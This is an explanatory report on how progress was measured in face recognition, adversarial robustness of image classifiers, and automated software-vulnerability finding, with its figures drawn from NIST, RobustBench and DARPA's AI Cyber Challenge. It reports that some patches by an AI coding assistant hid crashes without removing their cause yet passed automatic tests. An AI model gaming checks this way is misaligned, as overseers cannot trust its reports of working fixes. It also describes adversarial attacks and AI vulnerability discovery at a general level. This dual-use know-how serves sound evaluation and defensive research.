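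Progress on the easier photographs has slowed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk for the developer ROC, compared algorithms on NIST's one-to-one tests, which check whether two photographs show the same person. The ten best recent algorithms were barely more accurate on mugshots than the ten best that were over three years old. Errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border photographs and more than 3 on faces turned over 45 degrees from the camera. Paravision, another developer, reported in 2025 that its new version made 6.9% fewer errors than the last in one border test and 66.6% fewer when searching with mugshots taken in profile.

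Klare suggests that some of the tests may have saturated. The remaining mugshot errors could come from identical twins, poor photographs or mistakes in NIST's own labels, though stricter thresholds might still reveal differences between algorithms. A forecaster who extended the 2017 to 2022 trend would have overestimated progress on one-to-one mugshots. However, NIST's one-to-many mugshot tests continue to show improvement, and Klare believes that errors on difficult photographs are still falling exponentially. No regular NIST test covers some of the fastest-moving uses, such as matching a selfie to an identity card. Developers have a commercial interest in saying that progress continues, and without a regular test nobody can check their claims about these uses.

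### Why hidden images make the gains credible

Scores on a benchmark can rise because developers have overfitted their systems to its particular images, and these gains disappear on new images. NIST guards against this by keeping its test images from developers. Developers submit finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers, so they can't train on the test photographs or look up which faces their algorithm got wrong. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) lists the use of withheld images as a feature of the tests, along with their independence and repeatability.

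Developers still get some information about the test. In 2018 they could submit up to seven algorithms and received technical feedback after each phase, so a company could keep the version that happened to score best. But this effect is far too small to explain the gains. The repeated test included about 50,000 searches for people who were in the gallery. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first about 2,050 times in 2013 and about 115 times in 2018, a drop of more than 1,900. If all 127 algorithms submitted in 2018 had been equally good, the luckiest would typically have had only about 30 fewer misses than the average.

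The old test was repeated exactly, so easier photographs can't explain the gains either. Public face benchmarks offered much weaker evidence. According to Grother and colleagues, academic researchers had mostly used Labeled Faces in the Wild, an easy test because it compares only two photographs at a time and tolerates many false matches.

However, because the test images are secret, developers can't tell whether they are working on solvable problems, so Klare would like NIST to analyse the remaining errors and share the findings. A test with hidden images may also be unrepresentative, since an algorithm can be excellent on mugshots it has never seen and still fail on footage from a street camera.

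### Face research or deep learning in general?

Face recognition has three of the 2018 list's four signs of a promising task. Developers get an immediate signal of progress, because a computer can check each match against a known identity. Labelled photographs are abundant, and comparing two faces requires no broad understanding of the world. The missing sign is a perfect simulation of the task, since nobody can calculate exactly how a given face will look ten years from now in different light.

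But at least two of these signs were just as visible in 2010, when progress was slow. The list can help identify a tractable task, but not when the gains will come. The list also appeared after most of the gains in NIST's repeated test, so the match is not a successful forecast.

After 2013, developers replaced their old algorithms with deep convolutional neural networks, the type of network that had succeeded on ImageNet. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to this change. The innovations they mention include ResNet and Inception, which researchers first built for naming objects in photographs, so face recognition benefited from work on images in general.

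Growth in face research alone does not explain the speed-up well. Progress became about five times as fast, going from one halving in six years to one in 13 months. With θ constant, the formula for research returns implies that this would require at least five times as much research input if λ is 1, and about 27 times as much if λ is 0.5. The number of papers on face recognition grew slowly between 2015 and 2019. Company staffing may have grown faster, but a jump in θ, meaning that each researcher could suddenly achieve more, fits the timing better.

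Re-identification, a neighbouring task, shows a similar pattern. Accuracy on its Market-1501 benchmark improved a lot between 2014 and 2019, then levelled off at 95%. Acharya and colleagues cite the field's most popular paper of 2019, which suggested that general methods for training neural networks had contributed more to this progress than methods specific to re-identification. This is one paper's judgment about one benchmark, but it is striking because the field's research output had quadrupled.

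Work specific to faces still mattered. Early research on faces with deep networks used photographs of about 10,000 people, and later training sets covered about 10 million. The general designs were public, yet error rates in one NIST scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. Some developers reduced their misses as much as fivefold between February and June 2018. Differences this large probably come from data, tuning and skill. General deep learning seems to have made the large gains possible, and work on faces determined which developers achieved them. The available figures don't show exactly how much each contributed.

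### From a vendor test to police use

The lowest error rates are for good photographs, and even those produce more errors as the time between them grows. In NIST's 2018 ageing test, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches when the photographs were two years apart and in 1.6% when they were 18 years apart. A weaker algorithm's failure rate rose from 2.1% to 15.4% in the same comparison. For at least 10% of images, age or poor quality could make a correct match score too low to distinguish from false positives, so a person had to decide.

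All five algorithms in NIST's 2018 twin test confused identical twins and same-sex fraternal twins. Grother (2024) still listed twins as an unsolved problem, along with many developers' failure to equalise false positives between demographic groups.

The gaps between groups can be very large because a system normally applies one threshold to everybody. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST, which uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, warns that such ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery and don't carry over to other galleries. But its gallery contained only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which is unlikely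 to explain a 200-fold gap on its own. IDEMIA Public Security claims a top-tier result on this measure. The spread between algorithms suggests that developers can reduce the problem if they work on it.

Police searches involve difficulties that NIST's test does not measure. The suspect may not be in the gallery, and the photograph may come from a cheap camera at a bad angle. A human reviewer also has to choose among the candidate matches, and Grother and colleagues describe human review as error-prone. The team tested prototypes from company laboratories and advised buyers to check whether their installed software was older.

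Live surveillance is harder still because almost everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are wanted. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best 2018 result for 12 million mugshots was a miss rate of 10.7%. With those error rates, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones a day. An algorithm that missed nobody would add only one more correct alarm. To reduce false alarms, the operator would have to use the better algorithm with a stricter threshold.

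## Defending image classifiers against manipulated inputs: heavy research and small gains

Face recognition received heavy research and improved quickly. Researchers have also worked hard to defend image classifiers, which name what a photograph shows, but with much smaller gains. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and a classifier's ability to label such photographs correctly adversarial robustness. Robustness matters wherever someone gains from fooling a classifier, such as one that reads road signs or blocks banned images.

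### Measuring robustness

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. In one of the most studied settings, an attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whichever permitted change the attacker makes. A photograph x with the correct label y counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier f satisfies:

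f(x + δ) = y for every change δ whose 3,072 entries all lie between −8 and 8

Researchers cannot test every possible change to a photograph. With 17 possible values for each number, one photograph has up to 17^3,072 versions, a figure with almost 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. This count gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed.

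RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, tests every entry with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. For comparison, it includes a classifier with no defence, which labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but 0.0% under attack.

### How much research there has been

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list of all the papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018) put the total at over 1,000 on a page last updated in November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group at Waseda has continued the list using a program trained on Carlini's choices, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, including 226 in August.

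These totals overstate the effort behind any one benchmark. The list covers attacks as well as defences, and many recent papers concern robots, poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. The Waseda program also includes any paper it scores at 40% or more, so its selection may differ from what Carlini would have chosen.

Carlini gave a narrower figure in 2020, of 50 to 100 defences submitted to the latest round of each of the three main machine-learning conferences. That makes 150 to 300 submissions in about a year, though some defences may have gone to more than one conference.

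### Slow gains on RobustBench

These were the best robust scores on CIFAR-10 at different times, beside the same classifier's ordinary accuracy:

| Published | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A rise of almost 30 points is substantial, but it is small compared with the gains in face recognition. The share of photographs that the best defence got wrong under attack fell from 56% to 26%, halving about once every five to six years. The best face recognition algorithms halved their misses in 13 to 22 months, depending on the threshold. The leading defence of 2024 still lost 20 points of accuracy under attack.

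More papers did not bring faster gains. The best score rose by 15 points between 2018 and the end of 2019, when Carlini's list had somewhat over 1,000 entries. It rose by another 14 points over the next five years, while the list grew by roughly 12,000 entries. Points become harder to gain as a score rises, so the share of remaining errors eliminated is a fairer measure. That share was 28% in the first period and 35% in the second, but the second period was much longer and had many times as many papers.

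### Gains that vanished on re-testing

Many early defences were far weaker than their inventors believed. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) recalls how he and two colleagues re-tested the defences from one of the main conferences of 2018. The vast majority had added no real robustness. They blocked the standard attacks, but slightly modified attacks still succeeded. Two years later, Carlini and three others chose thirteen newer defences, expecting to find progress, and defeated all of them.

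Researchers had become more careful in the meantime. Ten of the thirteen papers included attacks designed specifically against their own defence, but those attacks were too weak. Carlini says the failures happened because testing a defence properly is difficult, there were too few expert reviewers, and inventors had little reason to try hard to break their own defences, since they couldn't publish the ones they broke.

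Even a few weak tests can distort measured progress, because it depends on the best published score. Suppose 100 defences each have a true robust accuracy of 45%. If 99 teams test theirs well but one uses a weak attack and reports 70%, the best published score rises by 25 points although robustness has not improved.

RobustBench removes much of this error by running the same attacks on old and new defences. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, notes that AutoAttack had given lower scores than the original publications in almost all cases. Of the 98 defences in the CIFAR-10 ranking, 19 came out after the 2018 entry in the table above but score below it. Some were designed for speed or small size, which may explain their low scores. But four of the 19 have a robust accuracy below 2%, and leading conferences had accepted two of those four.

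Even the standard attacks can miss weaknesses. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but further attacks lowered its score to 64.20%. Another, from June 2024, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% and lost first place. NIST can test every face recognition algorithm on the same hidden photographs, but each defence may need a new attack to test it fairly. RobustBench therefore accepts results from outside researchers and ranks defences by the lowest score anyone has found.

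### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Participants had to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. For each prediction they gave a range of outcomes with probabilities as well as a central estimate. The results for June 2022 were:

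| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The record had not improved since March 2021, before the contest began. The result was still within the forecasters' 90% range. Their errors on MATH and MMLU were more serious, because both results fell outside the 90% ranges for those benchmarks.

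Much of the MATH error was due to timing. The record jumped from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier.

If the 2021 defence had kept its 71.28%, the robustness forecast would have been slightly too low instead of nearly four points too high. The forecasters were therefore predicting both how good the new defences would be and how well other researchers would test them.

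*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviewed the next round for MATH and MMLU only. MATH had reached 69.6%, within Hypermind's range, but MMLU had again risen far above Hypermind's range. Robustness also improved, and a 2023 conference paper reported 70.69%. The score forecasters had expected by June 2022 therefore arrived about a year late.

In the first round, AI progress was faster than forecast on three measures, by an average of 17 points, but slightly slower on robustness. One participant in a later forecasting tournament took the MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". That was reasonable advice for MATH, but it would have made the robustness forecast worse. A forecaster who had added 17 points to the robustness forecast would have predicted 87% and missed by 20 points instead of four.

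Extrapolating from past robustness scores would also have misled the forecasters. The best score rose by almost eight points a year between 2018 and March 2021, and at that rate it would have reached about 76% by June 2022. The forecasters expected progress to slow down but not to stop.

One contest with four benchmarks is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Prizes averaged about $20 per participant for each question, and Steinhardt ranked the Hypermind forecasters last among the groups whose predictions he compared. Other evidence on the direction of errors is mixed. Open Philanthropy (2023), in a review of AI forecasts on the website Metaculus, cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which forecasts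 for 2025 were mostly close, except on one hacking benchmark, where people expected too little progress.

### Why the gains stayed small

Some critics think the field chose an artificial problem. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* recalls the author's first impression that adversarial examples had little practical use, because the attacker needed exact control over pixels and access to the classifier's inner workings. Researchers have since fooled classifiers with printed photographs and stickers, including stickers on a stop sign, so the danger isn't confined to digital files. But real attackers are not limited to changes of 8 out of 255, so a high score on CIFAR-10 would not prove that a classifier can withstand them.

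The artificial setting makes the benchmark a poorer guide to security, but it does not explain why the score rose so slowly. Go is artificial too, and computers came to play it extremely well. Carlini also complains that reviewers preferred defences that claimed to work against every kind of attacker and rejected more modest ones. This may have steered effort away from useful work on narrower problems. But progress was slow even on RobustBench, where all the CIFAR-10 defences faced the same limit on changes to the image.

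A lack of computing power is a more plausible explanation. Steinhardt attributes the 2023 gain on MMLU mainly to larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4, which held the record, had no additional training for that benchmark. Robustness research benefited much less from these models because its records came from classifiers that researchers had trained specifically for the task. Image generation did provide some help. The 2023 records relied on 50 million synthetic training images, and the paper that reported the 70.69% score credits better diffusion models, a type of image generator.

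In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out the first scaling laws for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from photographs that an attack has altered. These laws are formulas that relate performance to quantities such as model size and the amount of training data. The team found that earlier work had used some of its computing power inefficiently. The team's best model, which set the 2024 record of 73.71%, trained on 300 million synthetic photographs, 6,000 times the 50,000 real ones that CIFAR-10 provides for training.

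The leaderboard also gives a rough idea of how much a larger network helps. Bartoldson and colleagues entered two networks, both trained with 300 million synthetic photographs. The larger one, four to five times the size of the other judging by depth and width, scored 73.71% and the smaller one 71.59%, so the extra size removed about 7.5% of the errors. If every further increase of that kind removed another 7.5% of the remaining errors, halving them would take nine increases and a network almost a million times as large. Two networks are too few to establish such a rule, and more data or better methods could change it, but increasing size alone looks like a very inefficient way to reduce errors.

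Other entries suggest that methods and data mattered at least as much as network size. The 2019 record-holder used a network design called WideResNet-28-10. By 2024, the best score for that design had risen from 59.53% to 67.73%, without a larger network. The overall record rose 14 points in the same period, so this gain was equal to 8 of them. Much of it probably came from synthetic data. When two teams trained this design with the same 20 million synthetic images, the 2024 method beat the 2023 method by only 0.4 points.

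The problem is probably hard, partly because a defence has to hold against every permitted change, while an attacker needs only one that works. In Jason Wei's terms, the task is also difficult to verify, because a quick check may not reflect a solution's true quality. The exception is a classifier that comes with a mathematical proof. One such entry provably withstands every permitted change on 32.24% of the photographs, but it labels only 44.73% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

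The checklist from the 2018 report would have made robustness look promising. The task has an exact mathematical definition, a computer can simulate the attacks, labelled photographs are plentiful, and recognising a ship takes little common sense. Short-term signals of progress also exist, but they were misleading for years. A forecaster using the checklist would also have needed to check whether those signals were reliable.

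Defences also struggle on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of images to CIFAR-10's ten. The leading CIFAR-100 defence on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% but a robust accuracy of only 42.66%. This gap of almost 33 points is wider than the 20-point gap on CIFAR-10.

The strongest evidence that the problem is hard comes from between March 2021 and 2023, when more than twenty new defences joined the CIFAR-10 ranking without beating the record. The 2024 record still stood in April 2026, but the ranking then contained no defences from 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have stopped submitting defences as their attention moved to language models, so the recent lack of progress may partly reflect reduced effort.

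## Finding software vulnerabilities: flawed datasets, funded competitions and general-purpose models

Weak attacks had inflated many of the published scores for image-classifier defences. Research on finding software vulnerabilities had a similar problem, mostly because of its data. These vulnerabilities are flaws in a program that an attacker could exploit, so finding them helps attackers as well as defenders, who can repair them. Measured progress came first from academic work on specialised classifiers, then from competitions funded by a government agency, and increasingly from general-purpose models.

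### Classifiers that read code

Most of the academic work treated the problem as classification, in which a model reads one function, a self-contained block of code, and predicts whether it is vulnerable. Training such a model takes thousands of labelled functions, and labelling them by hand is slow even for experts. Researchers building the largest datasets instead collected the changes that programmers had made to fix known vulnerabilities, and labelled the earlier version of every changed function as vulnerable. But programmers often alter neighbouring code in the same change, so many of the functions labelled vulnerable were harmless.

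*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compiled expert checks of the labels in vulnerability datasets. In BigVul, a popular dataset, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable were vulnerable. The figure for Devign was 24%, even though its builders had recruited people to help with the labelling. The best of the large, automatically labelled datasets reached 60%. One dataset with hand-checked labels reached 94% but had only about 800 vulnerable functions.

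The datasets also leaked answers. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training data, as were 18.9% in another dataset. A model could get these right by memorizing them. Researchers also usually split the functions at random, so a model might train on code from 2019 and be tested on code from 2015.

Ding and colleagues merged four of the datasets into a cleaner one, PrimeVul. They removed spaces and line breaks so that copies with different layouts became identical, then kept one of each. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a fix had changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. The first rule gave correct labels 86% of the time and the second 92%. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and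 228,800 harmless ones.

The usual score in this field is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model flags 100 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, and misses another 150 vulnerable ones, its precision is 50%, its recall 25% and its F1 33%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so when vulnerable functions are rare, a model can't get a good score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

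Ding and colleagues trained five language models for code on each dataset. StarCoder2, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the highest F1 on BigVul:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 of StarCoder2 | Range for all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 62.88 to 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 1.91 to 5.82% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 18.05 to 21.43% |

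The last row gives the fairer comparison because the models there were trained on clean data. StarCoder2's score still fell by 50 points.

Part of that loss occurs because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision even if a model is just as good at telling the two kinds of function apart. Ding and colleagues also used a measure that rarity does not affect, the share of vulnerable functions a model catches when it may raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless ones. StarCoder2 caught 31% on BigVul and 10% on PrimeVul, so most of the apparent ability did disappear. The PrimeVul test contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 harmless functions, so StarCoder2 gave about 72 correct warnings and up to 126 false ones. Simple accuracy would have hidden this failure. StarCoder2 classified 97.02% of the functions correctly, slightly below the 97.32% that a program would score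 by calling every function harmless.

The old benchmark, BigVul, could also mislead forecasters about whether performance improved as models grew. StarCoder2 has more than 100 times as many parameters as CodeT5, the smallest of the five models at 60 million. StarCoder2 scored 3.3 points higher than CodeT5 on BigVul, but 1.7 points lower after training on PrimeVul, the cleaner dataset.

General-purpose models did not do much better at the time. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 564 test pairs in PrimeVul, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 labelled both correctly in 12.9% of the pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It scored below random guessing because it usually gave both versions the same label, which a random guesser does only about half the time. When it gave them different labels, it was right about 73 times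 and wrong about 47 times, so it had a weak ability to tell them apart.

In March 2024 Ding and colleagues concluded that useful vulnerability detection was still a long way off and might need fundamentally new approaches. They also suspected that it was unfair to ask a model to judge a function in isolation. Whether a function is safe often depends on code the model isn't shown, such as an input check elsewhere in the program. The format remained in use, though, and *Learning to Focus* (2025) used PrimeVul as its vulnerability detection dataset.

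### Malware detectors that trained on the future

Research on a neighbouring problem, detecting malicious Android apps, had already shown that high scores can depend on how the training and test data are split. Published F1 scores for this task went as high as 0.99 out of 1, so Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked in *TESSERACT* whether the problem was solved. They ran two prominent detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when training and test apps were drawn at random from the whole period, but 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

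Malicious apps come in families of close variants, which explains much of the fall. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data, so the detector only has to recognise variants of apps it was trained on. In real use, a detector also has to deal with families that didn't exist when it was trained.

The share of malware in the data also affected the scores. The best score in one of the original papers came from data that was 86% malware, although most estimates for real Android apps lie between 6% and 10%. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the weaker detector scored 0.96 even when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, but a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test.

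Pendlebury and colleagues included their own earlier work among the studies with unrealistic tests, and attributed the problem partly to the extra work of testing by date. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, adds that detectors may not stay consistent over time even with continued retraining. This is harder to fix than duplicates, because attackers keep changing what the benchmark measures.

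### Two competitions that paid for attention

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid teams to try to build machines that would find flaws, prove they existed and repair them without human help, rather than judge whether a given piece of code was flawed.

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge drew 104 registered teams in 2014, of which 28 reached the qualifying round in June 2015. The teams' machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. DARPA (2015) reported that the teams together fixed all 590 flaws known to the organisers. LegitBS (2016), a group that ran hacking contests, reported that the teams had found flaws in more than 99 of the programs. Seven teams received $750,000 each to prepare for a final in August 2016. eWeek reported that programme manager Mike Walker put the total investment at about $55 million over three years.

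In the final, machines competed against each other over 96 rounds, which took a little over nine hours according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. A machine earned points when its attacks worked against the other teams' programs, and the organisers also judged whether its own repairs were secure (USENIX, 2018). Chris Eagle, who stressed that he was not speaking for DARPA, wrote on the Dailydave mailing list (2017) that the machines had proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 sets of programs.

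Before the winner, Mayhem, entered a contest against human experts, Walker said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that any finish except last would be "shocking". Mayhem was not part of the wave of deep learning that was then transforming face recognition. David Brumley, who led the winning team, preferred the word "autonomous" to "artificial intelligence". He told IoT World Today, in *Startup Creates Application Security Tools to Scale*, that a system can make decisions a human would normally make without using deep neural networks.

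The second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and was built around language models. The organisers planted flaws in well-known open-source software. Teams submitted nearly 40 systems for the semifinal, which used five projects, including the Linux kernel (DARPA, 2024). The final in August 2025 ran for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists each team's budget as $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language model use.

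| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Custom programs on a custom operating system | Real open-source projects, with source code |
| Payment to each finalist before the final | $750,000 | $2 million |
| Prizes for the top three | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |
| First round | Flaws found in more than 99 of 131 programs | 22 of 59 planted flaws found (37%), 15 patched (25%) |
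| Final | Flaws proved in 20 of 82 sets of programs (24%) | 54 of 63 planted flaws found (86%), 43 patched (68%) |

At the award ceremony for the 2025 final, DARPA counted 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. It later corrected the total to 63. The corrected statement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), in one place describes the new patching figure of 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found in the final, compared with 68% (15 of 22) in the semifinal. The share of found flaws that were patched therefore rose only moderately, and most of the gain came from finding more flaws.

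These are also pooled totals, in which a flaw counts as found if any team found it. No single system found all 54.

DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task. Programme manager Carney's closing presentation in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* shows that this was the cost per successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these. Several teams could each make several successful submissions for the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, excluding salaries and prize money. This is more than forty times the advertised figure, though it may still be cheap.

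### Did the money cause the gain?

The rise from 37% to 86% in one year looks like strong evidence that funded attention works. The finalists had $2 million each, another year of work and three practice rounds. However, several other things changed between the semifinal and the final:

- **The language models improved.** At least two of the three models that each team used most in the final came out in 2025, after the semifinal.
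- **The flaws were different ones, in different software.** The final drew on more than twenty projects instead of five. In two thirds of its scored tasks, the system received a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws there, which narrows the search.
- **The rules became easier on good patchers.** In the semifinal, a system could patch only flaws that it had found and proved itself. The final dropped this rule, and also let teams run their systems in the cloud instead of a tightly restricted environment.

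The smaller number of teams, by contrast, may make the comparison understate how much the best systems improved, because nearly 40 systems together should find more flaws than seven of the same quality.

Neither competition kept its tasks fixed from one round to the next, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. In the earlier competition, the success rate fell from about three quarters of the programs in the qualifying round to about a quarter in the final, although the finalists had each received $750,000 and worked for another 13 months. The organisers had written new programs for the final, and proving a vulnerability against live opponents is a stricter standard than finding a flaw, so the drop is not evidence that the machines had become worse.

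The funding also depended on how promising the work looked. DARPA designed the second competition to exploit recent advances in language models, so the money arrived just as the task was becoming more tractable. The funding therefore can't serve as an instrumental variable for estimating how research effort affects progress.

A better experiment would run the 2024 systems with 2025 models, and the 2025 systems with 2024 models, all on the same set of flaws. This would separate the gains from better models from the gains from another year of engineering. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, which makes part of this possible, but the older models may not remain available for long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future competitions take the simpler step of entering their own basic systems as a reference point.

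### What language models added in the final

Zhang and colleagues tried older methods on the flaws from the final. One was fuzzing, a standard way of testing software in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. Ordinary fuzzing, which needs no language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, more than half, with each attempt lasting up to six hours. The fuzzers had some advantage, because Zhang and colleagues ran them only where they knew a flaw was reachable, while the teams' systems had to search everywhere.

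| Language of the software | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing | Found by the teams but not by fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |

The teams found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these. Most teams beat the fuzzing results, although nearly all of them also used ordinary fuzzing and only a few had built more advanced versions that needed no language model. One team used only ordinary fuzzing and language models and still found several of the extra flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change, so the models' advantage was clearest when the task indicated roughly where to look.

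This is better evidence about cause than the comparison between rounds, because both sides are tested on the same flaws. It still doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the people who built tools around it. Several members of Zhang's team also work at the university behind the winning entry, though the team openly reports that entry's failures.

Engineering explains much of the ranking. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three. A low score in this contest may therefore be weak evidence of whether the underlying model can find flaws.

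Claude Code, a general programming assistant from Anthropic, correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws without such engineering or any specialisation in security. Zhang and colleagues gave it each flaw with an input that triggered it, and three runs on each flaw cost about $120 in total. Its patches for another 20 flaws passed every automatic test, but two human reviewers rejected them, for example because they hid the crash without removing its cause or changed what the program did. Automatic scoring alone would have put the success rate at 84% instead of 52%.

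Finding a flaw is therefore easier to verify than patching one. A computer can confirm in seconds that an input crashes a program, which proves that something is wrong, but no such quick test proves that a repair is right. If Wei's argument about verifiability holds, models should improve faster at finding flaws than at fixing them, which would favour attackers wherever defenders can't patch quickly. Most of the gain between the two rounds was in finding flaws, which is consistent with this prediction, but the rounds are too different to test it.

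### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws are imperfect evidence of a system's ability, because the organisers modelled many of them on past vulnerabilities that may appear in a language model's training data. A model cannot have memorised a previously unreported flaw. The systems found one such flaw in the semifinal, in the database program SQLite3, and every team found at least one in the final.

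Counts of the real vulnerabilities found in the final differ. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18, six in C software and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, of which the systems had patched 12. Neither figure shows how many vulnerabilities the projects' maintainers confirmed. DARPA said its 18 were still being disclosed. In one case, the maintainers had already found and patched the same flaw independently, which strongly confirms that flaw but not the others.

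These discoveries relied on general-purpose models. Carney lists the three models each team used most, all of which came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also donated credits. Two teams trained open models for the task, but only one used its model in the final. Most of the specialised work went into elicitation, such as dividing the problem into steps, connecting the models to testing tools and checking their answers.

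The teams disagreed about how much of that work was necessary. Trail of Bits, which came second, used language models only for the parts that traditional tools handled badly, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, which came third, relied on language models for most of its methods. Its leader, Tyler Nighswander, told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that the system would still function without its non-AI part. The contest did not test this claim, but the results give it some support. Theori scored more points than any other team for finding flaws in Java software, where ordinary fuzzing had done worst. It also lost the most points for inaccurate submissions, and would have finished second without that penalty.

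General-purpose models also make effort harder to measure. Another finalist, Fuzzing Brain, had a language model write over 90% of its system's code. Counting researchers or working hours would make this team's effort look small, although the team finished fourth out of seven. Better models can thus both raise scores on a task and reduce the human work needed to reach them.

The competition ended before Anthropic claimed spillover for Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of that model and the hacking-competition benchmark Cybench both use prepared targets, so they can't confirm flaws in software that people use. The most useful figure for that purpose is the number of reported flaws that maintainers accept as real, ideally alongside the number they reject. A developer that publishes only its total discoveries leaves out the false alarms, just as reporting high recall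 without precision does.

### Two mistakes open to a forecaster in 2020

In 2020, the vulnerability-detection datasets Devign and BigVul were new, and each offered thousands of real functions and a convenient score. The first mistake for a forecaster who followed only this specialised literature would have been to take high scores on such data as a sign that machines could soon detect vulnerabilities in new code. Four years later, models much larger than those of 2020 caught about 10% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The forecaster could have suspected a problem, since Pendlebury and colleagues had already published their results on Android malware.

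A forecaster who recognized that the datasets were flawed could have made the opposite mistake and predicted years of slow progress. Without the inflated scores, the literature showed very little ability and no sign that larger models or better training would help. But 17 months after the PrimeVul paper appeared, the seven finalists together found 86% of the flaws that DARPA had planted.

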